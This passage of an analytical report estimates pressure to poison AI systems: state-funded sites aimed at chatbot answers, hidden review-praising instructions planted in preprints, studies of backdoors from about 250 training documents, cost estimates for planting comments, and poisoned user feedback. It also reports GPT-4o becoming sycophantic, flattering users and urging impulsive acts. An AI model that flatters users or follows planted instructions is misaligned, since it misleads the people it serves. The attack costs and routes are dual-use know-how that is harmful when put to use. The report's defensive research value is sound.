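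American law requires agents of foreign governments to file their contracts, so spending figures are available for campaigns on behalf of Israel. According to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, Israel hired Clock Tower X in August 2025. The firm's owner, Brad Parscale, managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign for much of the race. The contract calls for websites that will "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Clock Tower X has since set up at least 11 sites with names such as Paxpoint and Justorium, each with a notice that the firm runs it for the State of Israel. Parscale confirmed the sites' purpose and said that they correct false claims.

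Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the whole contract at $46.5 million, which covers more than influencing chatbots. Responsible Statecraft, which reported on an early $6 million version, found that at least 80 per cent of the content was for young people on TikTok, podcasts and similar outlets. The filings don't show how much is spent on the websites.

The evidence that the campaign works is mixed. The Washington Examiner tried to get ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to cite the sites and failed. A few months later, Drop Site asked a chatbot whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. It answered "Yes", and its top source was one of Parscale's sites, according to Democracy Now!'s *Trump's Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026). Disinformation experts who reviewed Drop Site's wider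 analysis thought the campaign was working. Parscale's team also claims success but has declined to provide data. A citation shows that the page reached the system, but the answer might have been the same without it.

A smaller campaign appeared in August 2026, when a new think tank called the Hanover Institute published 124 reports in nine days (Wullman, 2026, *124 reports in nine days*). Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) connects it to a public relations firm that works for the Israeli government and puts the cost at $100,000, which would be about $800 a report. Many of the titles are questions someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Who Is the Aggressor in the Israel-Palestine Conflict?"

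### How far the Pravda network got

Two studies from the spring of 2025 seem to disagree about whether the Pravda network has influenced chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found a rate of 5 per cent.

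| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots tested | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The difference in repeated claims has several possible causes. NewsGuard asked about each of 15 false claims in three ways: as an innocent user, as someone who assumed the claim was true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. It hasn't published separate results for the three styles or for individual chatbots, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 34 per cent came from innocent questions. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the claim with a warning, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

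The two studies differ much less than they appear to in how often answers linked to the Pravda network. Alyukov and colleagues collected 32 answers to each of 13 prompts. Ten of the prompts concerned obscure claims, five of them taken from NewsGuard, and 34 of the 320 answers to these prompts linked to the network. That is 11 per cent, almost the same as NewsGuard's 12 per cent. The other three prompts concerned false claims that major news organisations had widely debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them linked to the network.

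Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the main cause is "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so searches return other sources instead. Nearly all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot. Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda page to support a false claim, while most of the rest warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation campaign. But about ten presented the network as one side of conflicting reports, which a propagandist might consider a good result.

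Data voids explain where planted text works, but they don't rule out deliberate planting. A sensible attacker would choose subjects that nobody else covers, as Germain did with competitive hot-dog eating. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots that cite Russian state media, describes grooming as an attempt to exploit these voids. Alyukov and colleagues themselves accept that people can create voids artificially. But according to Lawfare, some false stories reach chatbots simply because they have spread so widely, not because anyone aimed them at AI.

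The study's most useful result for a forecaster is that an attacker may gain less than the volume of articles suggests. If planted pages surface only when a user asks about an obscure claim, few users will see them. A smaller gain doesn't reduce the estimate of poisoning pressure, because that estimate includes failed attempts.

Neither study can show what chatbots would have said if the network had never existed, because its articles come from Russian state media and other sites where a chatbot could have found the same claims. The pages can also reach chatbots indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to them in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts. Both studies are also small, and they tested models that are now well out of date, only in English. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department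 official, told Baker and Bengani that she worries more about smaller languages, where AI companies may have too few specialists to recognise manipulative sources.

### Authors who write to the reviewer's chatbot

Some academics have aimed at a much smaller audience, the AI systems that read their papers. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions to such systems in 17 preprints, mostly in computer science, from 14 institutions in eight countries. Human readers would normally not notice the instructions, which included giving only a positive review.

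One professor co-wrote a paper that contained an instruction to praise it. The professor told Nikkei that the instruction was there to catch reviewers who broke the rules by handing their work to a chatbot. An instruction to use an unusual word would catch them just as well, without benefiting the paper's authors.

Researchers who hide instructions in a paper can gain a lot, because acceptance at a leading conference helps decide who gets jobs and grants, and adding a sentence takes almost no effort. It is surprising that they did this under their own names, since a preprint, unlike a disposable Reddit account, stays on record and anyone can search it. In terms of the attack condition, they faced a heavy penalty F and must have thought the chance of exposure q was close to zero. It is unclear whether the instructions changed any real decision. Nikkei's search found seventeen of these preprints,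 and there may be more, but even several times as many would be a tiny share of the preprints in the field.

### People who want the data to be bad

Other people poison AI systems because they dislike them. In January 2026 The Register, a technology news site, reported on a project called Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to help feed corrupted text and code to the crawlers that collect training data. Its founders regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. The Register's source said five people were involved, some of whom worked at large American AI companies.

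Nepenthes, which an anonymous developer released in January 2025, has a narrower target. The program traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, and can fill those pages with nonsense. Many site owners who use such tools are angry about crawlers that ignore their requests to stay away and run up their bills. These owners save money when a crawler gives up, and they would probably stop using the tools if crawlers respected their requests. Nothing an AI company could plausibly offer would satisfy the founders of Poison Fountain.

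In October 2024, users of a London forum on Reddit began praising Angus Steakhouse, a chain that many Londoners consider a tourist trap. They hoped that search engines and AI systems would send visitors there instead of to the good restaurants. Each user could gain at most a slightly shorter queue, so the joke was surely a large part of the appeal.

None of these groups has shown that it made a model worse, and the question of how much of their text survives filtering applies to pretraining data in general. They matter to a forecast because their numbers don't depend on how much they could profit from an AI system's answers. Like Wikipedia's vandals, they make so little effort that a little satisfaction is enough to justify it. Unlike most vandals, they can't be motivated by the wish for an immediate audience, because they choose the slowest route and will never see the result. Their numbers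 are more likely to follow public hostility to AI and the supply of easy tools.

### Whether attempts grew with use or with publicity

Reports of attacks have multiplied since early 2025, but that doesn't prove that attacks have become more common. The Pravda network had been publishing for almost three years when it became famous as an attack on AI. Some Reddit moderators seem to have recognised the promotional posts in their forums only after Zhang and colleagues described the method. And some fraudsters would have posted fake support numbers anyway to get them into Google's ordinary search results.

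Contracts and plans are better evidence because they are dated. Israel's August 2025 agreement required its contractor to influence chatbot answers. The Social Design Agency's January 2026 plan for Germany set a monthly target for AI platforms. Companies such as RedRover now sell placement in AI answers. Customers would have had little reason to pay for this before many people asked chatbots for advice, so at least the paid attempts have probably grown with chatbot use.

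Publicity may have added to the growth as well as revealing it. A headline claiming that chatbots repeat Russian propaganda a third of the time is good advertising for anyone who sells such campaigns to governments. Stephen Colbert's jokes about vandalising Wikipedia may similarly have encouraged vandalism while drawing attention to it.

Researchers could separate the two by sampling old Reddit threads and counting promotional comments by when they were posted, rather than when someone noticed them. A sharp change in what a popular AI system cites would be another test. If the system stopped using Reddit, sellers who check their results should post less within weeks, while those who have only heard that chatbots read Reddit would carry on as before.

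## How to judge the pressure on web-scraped training data

Anyone can publish text on the web, but planted text changes a chatbot through pretraining only if it gets into the training data, there is enough of it to change the model, and the change survives the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In the attack condition, p is the chance that all three happen. Researchers have measured parts of p, mostly in small models. The payoff v depends on what the attacker wants the model to do, and the attack that seems to need the fewest resources is worth very little to most attackers.

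### How much planted text gets in

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a comment planted on someone else's web page ends up in training data. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies together the shares of comments that pass each step a developer uses to turn web pages into training data. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and the filters came from Dolma 3, an openly published training dataset.

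| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Crawled pages that carry comments | 3.4% |
| Planted comments that survive conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| Surviving comments whose page then passes the filters | 5.5% |
| All three steps | 0.13% |

Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in copies of the crawled pages, without posting anything on real websites, and ran the copies through the filters. Simple rules on features such as length and repetition passed 28.8 per cent of the pages, a test for English passed 40.4 per cent of those, and a program that scores writing quality passed 47.1 per cent of what was left, for a combined share of 5.5 per cent. A developer who wanted every language would drop the English test, which would raise the combined share to about 14 per cent if the other filters worked as before.

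The 0.13 per cent is an average over all crawled pages, nearly 97 per cent of which have no comments. A comment that somebody manages to post has about a 4 per cent chance of reaching the training data. Both figures are probably too high for Dolma 3, because the simulation left out moderators and spam filters, and fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account. Large AI companies keep their filters secret, so the figures for their models could be higher or lower.

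Attackers seem to gain little from putting extra effort into wording. Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite false claims over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the claims did not survive filtering significantly more often. The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the article above it.

Advertisements, the obvious route for a company with money, don't work. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages. Most slots were empty containers that fill only when a browser opens the page. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser and still found no advertiser's words in the text that a crawler would collect.

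### How many documents a backdoor needs

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular phrase, called the trigger, appears in its input. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger.

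The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet needed no more planted documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of their training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

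Together, the two results imply that, at an inclusion rate of 0.13 per cent, getting 250 comments into the data means trying about 190,000 pages, of which roughly 6,400 would have comments. The earlier link spam example assumed that posting on a million blogs costs $100. At that price, 190,000 attempts would cost $19, and almost anyone with something to gain would be above the entry threshold.

The combination assumes that a comment works as well as a whole document. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments in the HalfLife simulation averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. If the total amount of planted text matters, an attacker needs about 8,400 comments in the data rather than 250. Getting that many in would mean posting more than 200,000 comments and trying over six million pages. Souly and colleagues didn't test documents as short as a comment, so the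 true number could be between these estimates or outside them.

### What a useful attack needs

Even six million attempts might be affordable, but the result would be a model that produces gibberish when somebody types an odd phrase. Few people would gain from that, and a supplement seller or a government would gain nothing. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a publisher might benefit by putting the trigger on its own pages so that AI systems fail when they retrieve them.

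More valuable behaviours are harder to plant. Zhang and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor that would make a chatbot comply with harmful requests, by poisoning 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token training set. The attempt failed because the models never learned to give coherent harmful answers, even with about 240 times as much planted text as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, says it is unclear whether that study's result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

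People who want to make a whole model worse, such as the founders of Poison Fountain, face a different problem. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predict ordinary text as the planted share of their training data grows. The damage was roughly

C × εᵃ

where ε is the planted share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Because the damage depends on the share, clean text dilutes it. If a developer trains on ten times as much text, saboteurs need ten times as much of their own just to keep ε the same.

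A company would more likely want the model to favour its products. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

Their results suggest that here, too, the amount of planted text matters more than its share. A model with 65 million parameters and a planted share of 0.01 per cent trained on about 260,000 planted tokens. A model with 709 million parameters and a planted share of 0.001 per cent trained on about 280,000. The models' preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points respectively, although the larger model trained on eleven times as much text overall. If each comment has 50 tokens and a 4 per cent chance of inclusion,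 an attacker would need to post around 140,000 comments to cause a shift of this size for a single pair of companies.

Changing a fact a model has already learned looks harder still. *Layer of Truth* (2025) further trained existing models on text containing false answers, such as "ball" in place of "puck". Even when at least nine-tenths of the relevant material was poisoned, the false answer beat the correct one only 55 to 64 per cent of the time. When all of it was poisoned, a visible shift appeared after only about 100,000 tokens, but an attacker on the open web can't remove the many pages that give the right answer.

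### What later training removes

The preference shifts described so far were measured in models that had finished pretraining but had not yet become chatbots. Graf and colleagues also measured how much of the shift remained after fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model further on examples of good answers. The table gives the shift towards the favoured company in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size.

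| Parameters | Planted share | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

In the larger model, a hundred times as much planted text made almost no difference after fine-tuning. The shifts of two or three points may not be real, since the test used only 20 comparisons for each of three pairs of companies. The planted text was also laid out like a chatbot conversation, a format that a developer could easily filter out. When the researchers removed the labels, so that the text looked more like an ordinary comment, the effect in the largest model disappeared.

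Zhang and colleagues found more lasting effects. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them and trained them again on people's preferences between answers. When 0.1 per cent of the initial training data was planted, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect, including one that made models favour particular products and false facts. The gibberish backdoor survived even at 0.001 per cent.

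The two studies may disagree about preferences because they used different data for later training. The amount of planted text doesn't explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used about 100 million planted tokens for 100 comparisons, or about a million each if they divided them evenly. Graf and colleagues' heaviest attack on the 1.3-billion-parameter model used about 52 million on one pair of companies, and most of its effect still vanished. A forecaster has to guess which study's later training is closer to commercial practice. Companies work hard on this stage, so I expect changed preferences to fade and simple backdoors to have a better chance of lasting.

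Larger models are not necessarily safer in general. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on partly poisoned data, and the larger ones usually learned the harmful behaviour faster. The poison was in the last stage of training, with nothing afterwards to remove it. A larger model may learn more from planted web text but also lose more of it during fine-tuning.

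### The animal-welfare edits

Editing Wikipedia seems to be a much easier way to change what models learn. Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose group of volunteers, made 125 edits to 115 pages, adding sourced material about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as fast-food chains and politicians. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) concludes that these edits measurably shape how language models handle animal welfare. Gnauck is a member of Pro-Animal Wikipedians.

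They first paired each of 36 edited sections with another section of the same article. A program then estimated which sections most influenced how an 8-billion-parameter model handled various questions. For questions about animal welfare, edited sections made up 68 per cent of the five most influential, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. For other questions about the same companies and people, they made up 52 per cent.

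The researchers then fine-tuned one 1-billion-parameter model on the campaign's text and another on unrelated Wikipedia text. They measured each model's perplexity, which is how badly it predicts a text, on animal-welfare text. The first model's perplexity was 32 per cent lower than the second's (8.4 versus 12.4).

These results show that, as expected, training on text about animal welfare makes a model better at predicting such text. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure what a chatbot says or compare the edits with animal-welfare text by other writers. The effect could therefore come entirely from the edits' subject rather than the campaign's slant.

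The larger claim, that the edits have already shaped the models millions of people use, is an argument rather than a measurement. *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a summary of the study, accepts that larger training sets could dilute the effect by 15 to 30 times, but puts the real dilution at two to five times because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and other websites repeat the same facts. But in the experiments that trained a model, the campaign's text made up half or all of the training documents. In a dataset of a billion documents, 118 edits would be about one in 8.5 million, and extra weight for Wikipedia closes very little of that gap. If other websites already repeat the facts, it is also less clear what the edits add.

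The campaign is a borderline case of poisoning because its edits are factual and follow Wikipedia's rules on sources, but the volunteers select facts to advance a cause. It is better evidence of why people attempt this than of whether it affects models. A small group with no money at stake is willing to do the work, partly because human readers see the edits at once. Any influence on a model takes no extra work, though readers of the summary pointed out the risk that other editors will reverse the changes.

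### Whether attackers control enough of the data

He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that research has exaggerated the threat. Most studies assume that an attacker can insert text into the training data, although developers clean their data thoroughly and rarely say what it contains. Attackers also lose control of their text once they release it, and they don't know what data or methods the developer will use in later stages, any of which may dilute the effect.

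Anthropic also says of the 250-document result that attackers were already limited mainly by their access to the data, since anyone who could guarantee that one page was included could always make it longer.

The HalfLife estimate answers part of this objection, because comments give an outsider who knows nothing about the developer a small but calculable chance of access. It also supports the other part, since fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. The objection is strongest for the private datasets that companies use in later training and weakest for the open web.

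It is weaker still for organisations that already publish on a huge scale. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long passages that matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent.

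Waight and colleagues tested the effect by giving a 13-billion-parameter model extra pretraining on state-scripted articles, then standard later training in English. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese text also moved the answers in that direction, but less. The model had seen little Chinese before and received the articles at the end of pretraining, so the same number of articles scattered through a large training set would probably have less effect.

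Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been unintentional. China wrote the articles for its own citizens, so they don't count as attempts to poison AI systems. But the entry threshold could be low for a state that decided to try, because a government that already pays for the articles can reach AI models at almost no extra cost. Even a small p and a modest payoff would be enough to justify an attempt.

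Smaller languages are more exposed because they have less text from other sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb, another large collection of web data. These articles made up as much as 17.8 per cent of the text in Uyghur.

### What filters and source weights cost an attacker

Filters increase the number of documents an attacker needs much more for some attacks than for others. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tried this and found that claims that one company was better than another survived in 65 per cent of documents, while gibberish survived in about 1 per cent. An attacker would therefore need about one and a half times as many documents to plant the same number of opinions, but more than 80 times as many to plant the same amount of gibberish.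 Rewriting is thus mainly a defence against the gibberish backdoor, which needs only 250 documents without it.

Developers can also exclude sources they distrust. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filter Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They cite restrictions by Latvia's media regulator on websites linked to Russian state-controlled media. They also filter Russian-language text by topic, because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, so the web mostly contains the official view.

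A list of banned websites would force a network such as Pravda to keep opening new sites, but it does much less against text that other people copy. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents in Waight and colleagues' study came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have left most of the state's wording in the data. Topic filters can catch copies, but they also remove independent writing on the same subjects.

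Giving trusted sources more weight makes a comment on an obscure blog less valuable to attackers and an edit to Wikipedia more valuable. This sends attackers to Wikipedia, where volunteers reverse bad edits. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that someone who could alter 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia could control 0.27 per cent of the training data for one open model, because Wikipedia supplied 4.3 per cent of that data. Their attacks needed less than that. But an alteration on such a scale would be hard to hide, and a developer who noticed could use an older copy. Wikipedia's share also varies between datasets. In Dolma 3 it is just 0.067 per cent of documents, although documents and tokens are not directly comparable.

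The most direct defence against planted comments would be to strip comments from pages before training, or to filter them separately from the article. Graf and colleagues suggest both, as well as comparing copies of a page from different dates to find later additions. Stripping would reduce p for this route almost to zero, but it would also remove genuine discussions. Outside forecasters and attackers usually can't tell whether a company strips comments.

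### Who would choose pretraining over retrieval

For an ordinary seller, retrieval is a much better choice than pretraining. In the earlier example, 1,000 people a month asked AI agents for the best antivirus program, and one planted comment that cost $5 earned $60 a month. Suppose the seller tried pretraining instead and achieved the 2.3-point shift that remained in Graf and colleagues' largest model at the lowest planted share. If that shift carried over directly into recommendations, 23 more people a month would hear about the product and the seller would earn $4.60. Planting enough text would take about 260,000 comments, which would cost $2,600 at one cent each.

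| | Retrieval | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Posted comments | 1 | about 260,000 |
| Cost | $5 | $2,600 |
| Income per month | $60 | $4.60 |
| Time to recover the cost, once the effect begins | less than 3 days | about 47 years |
| Delay before any effect | days | at least 5 months |

The calculation is crude, since it applies results from a small model to public products, but the gap is so large that considerable errors wouldn't close it. Targeting retrieval is also more certain, because the results are quick to check, while someone who targets pretraining can't easily tell what caused a new model's answers. *Beutler Ink's Researchers pursue link between Wikipedia and AI* mentions a case where AI platforms began showing the wrong man's photograph within 48 hours of its appearance on Wikipedia.

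Poisoning pretraining data looks more worthwhile as the audience grows, because the cost stays the same. With a million people asking each month, the same shift would earn $4,600 a month and recover its cost in less than three weeks once the model was in use. Deleting the comments later would not undo the shift. But companies with audiences that large tend to have reputations to protect, and they could spend the money on ordinary marketing with a more predictable result.

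The people most likely to target pretraining data therefore have a lasting interest and other reasons to publish. A government's articles and an animal welfare campaign's edits reach human readers before new models appear. Both groups would also gain influence over systems that answer without searching the web. None of this is useful to a fraudster, whose false telephone number may be out of service before the next model appears.

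Saboteurs are another exception. The dilution that Halder and colleagues measured makes sabotage harder as datasets grow, but it might not discourage people who act out of hostility to AI.

Much of the planted text in future training data will probably come from people who weren't trying to influence training. A fake recommendation posted on Reddit to influence today's search tools may still be there when a crawler collects pages for the next model. A forecaster should count it as an attempt to poison retrieval, and include it in the pretraining estimate only when estimating how much false text a developer has to remove. Counting it as an attempt on both would make pretraining look like a popular target when few people had chosen it.

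The hardest attacker to forecast is one who would gain enormously from a single backdoor, such as an intelligence agency that wants a coding model to write insecure programs under certain conditions. Nobody has shown that planted web pages can create such a backdoor in a finished commercial model. But if success were worth $100 million, a $1 million attempt would be worthwhile with just over a 1 per cent chance of success, ignoring any penalty. There may be only a handful of such attackers, and they would have good reason to hide their attempts, so a low count of known attempts is weak evidence that they aren't trying.

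## How to judge the pressure on training from user feedback

User feedback can reach a model's weights within hours, much sooner than web text, and anyone with an account can supply it. But the company that runs the model decides how much each vote counts, and usually keeps this secret. An attacker can therefore estimate the money and effort a vote takes far better than its effect on the model.

### From a click to a change in the model

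Developers first turn a click into a number, called the reward, and then train the model to produce answers that earn more of it. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, is a simple case. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give an example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If users accept a suggestion with probability u, its expected reward is

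0.75u − 0.25(1 − u) = u − 0.25

so the model learns to show only suggestions that users accept more than a quarter of the time. The real rule is more complicated, but this one is enough to show what an attacker would need. Suppose honest programmers accept a certain suggestion 20 per cent of the time. If 7 per cent of the people who saw it were fake users who always accepted it, the rate would rise to almost 26 per cent and the model would start showing it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so nobody could supply 7 per cent of them all. But 7 per cent of the people who use an obscure piece of software might be a handful of accounts.

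Chatbots get fewer clicks, so developers usually train a reward model, a separate program that predicts how people would judge any answer. When people choose between two answers, A and B, the reward model gives each a score, and the predicted chance that people prefer A is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices. The chatbot then learns from the scores, and never from the votes themselves.

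Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart symbols that people can attach to Meta AI's answers. Only about one answer in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers included 100,000 answers with hearts in their million training examples, about a hundred times the rate in real use. They then added the predicted chance of a heart to scores for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts.

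One user's influence depends on all of these choices. If somebody planted 1,000 hearts and all of them entered that dataset, those hearts would make up 1 per cent of its positive examples. If the company had drawn 100,000 hearts at random from ten million, only about ten of the planted ones would get in.

Each person's feedback also has more influence when a company trains a model on a smaller group of users. Jackson and colleagues are looking into versions of Composer for particular organisations and types of work. For such a version, a forecaster should compare the number of likely attackers with the size of that group, not with Cursor's whole user base.

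### How honest users moved GPT-4o

In April 2025 user feedback seems to have made a widely used model worse, with no attacker involved. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

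The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company's tests before release looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, completing the release on Friday, April 25. It recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

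OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and has not published a test that isolates the effect of the votes. Han and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of hearts better, because its three models differed only in the weight given to them. In a live test, the highest weight raised the rate of hearts by 28 per cent. But people often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and the share of answers containing "bye" also rose, from 0.7 to 2.8 per cent. In some conversations the model said goodbye in every reply.

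The users in both cases meant what they clicked, so neither case is poisoning. But both show that the weight given to a signal can matter more than the number of people behind it. OpenAI also tested the update partly with the same kind of votes used to train it, so testing could miss a bias that the votes had introduced.

The numbers in such tests can be small. Han and colleagues' middle weight raised hearts by 9.7 per cent, or about 97 extra hearts per million answers. An attacker could have produced the same result with a hundred fake hearts, but would have had to tell the versions apart, because the company assigned users to them at random.

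Comparing the reward model's results on two separate sets of prompts offers some protection. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model for social chat. The reward model scored version 12's answers above its predecessor's for 70.7 per cent of prompts from users, but for only 43.7 per cent of prompts from inside the company. Users then spent slightly less time or effort on version 12 than on its predecessor. The developers now treat a large gap between the two figures as a warning, and try to keep both below 65 per cent. This check might catch a crude attack through user traffic, but would probably miss one aimed at a single subject.

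### Tay and poisoned preference data

The best-known deliberate attack on a chatbot that learned from its users targeted Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day, after users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the worst posts only repeated what users had told Tay to say, so the episode is weaker evidence of poisoned learning than its reputation suggests. It is better evidence about the attackers' motives. They earned nothing, but like Wikipedia's vandals they saw the result immediately and had a large audience.

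Later research mostly concerns a quieter attacker, someone a company has hired to compare answers. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated annotators who marked the harmful answer as better whenever a secret trigger appeared in the question. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the comparisons, or 212 conversations, cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75 to 44 per cent when the trigger was present.

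The attacker had to poison about 5 per cent of the comparisons, roughly 2,100 conversations, to get the backdoor into the chatbot itself. Reward models were easy to corrupt, but the attacker couldn't label the new answers that the chatbot produced in the next stage of training. The attack also relied on one person both writing the question and judging the answers. Giving the two jobs to different people would make the attack harder, but would take more staff time.

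Researchers have since looked for attacks that need fewer false labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker can only reverse labels, and gives a method for reaching the same corrupted reward model with fewer reversals. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need many of them. It also cites an attack that reverses a small, carefully chosen set of existing comparisons. Choosing that set well requires a good idea of what is in the data, which an employee or contractor might have but an ordinary user would not.

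Some training uses no human votes. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that a method called GRPO is essentially immune to poisoned preferences when fixed rules check the answers, as they can in mathematics. The protection comes from the rules, not GRPO itself. The developers of the Meta chat model also used a variant of GRPO, to increase engagement, but a reward model supplied the scores. No fixed rule can check whether a reply is kind or a restaurant recommendation is good, so companies will probably keep asking people to judge.

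### What ordinary users' votes can do

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what someone with an ordinary account could achieve. The simulated attackers could choose their questions and votes but couldn't write the model's answers. They led the model to state a falsehood some of the time, then voted for the answers that contained it. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on these votes mixed with ordinary feedback.

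With 200 poisoned votes among 2,000, the main model picked a false claim about an invented animal in as many as 65 per cent of multiple-choice tests, up from 5 per cent. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 81 per cent. It was still 73 per cent when the researchers used only 100 poisoned votes and 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned votes matters more than their share of all votes.

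The ordinary feedback in the experiment was about other subjects, so it did not counter the attacker's votes. On a real service with millions of users, some people asking about the stock market would vote against the false news. The result therefore gives a company most reason to worry about subjects that hardly anyone but the attacker asks about, where few people would vote the other way. Planted web pages similarly work best where reliable sources have published little.

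The effect was also much weaker when the model answered in its own words. It wrote insecure code in 60 per cent of such tests, but the invented animal and the false news had almost no effect at ordinary levels of poisoning. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, the model gave false answers 16 per cent of the time. No seller could supply half of a large chatbot's feedback, and we can't tell from this test whether 5,000 votes would be enough among millions. The effects were also smaller with a second training method, where the false claim appeared in about 11 per cent of multiple-choice tests and 5 per cent of open answers.

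Insecure code is the most worrying of these results. The model could already write it, so the votes only had to make an existing behavior more common. Hillel and colleagues couldn't test the safeguards of commercial systems, and sampling alone could greatly change the number of votes an attacker needs. If a company used one vote in a hundred, an attacker who needed 200 in the training data would have to cast 20,000.

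### Rigging a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then calculates ratings with the same kind of formula that a reward model uses. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a high rank brings substantial promotional benefits.

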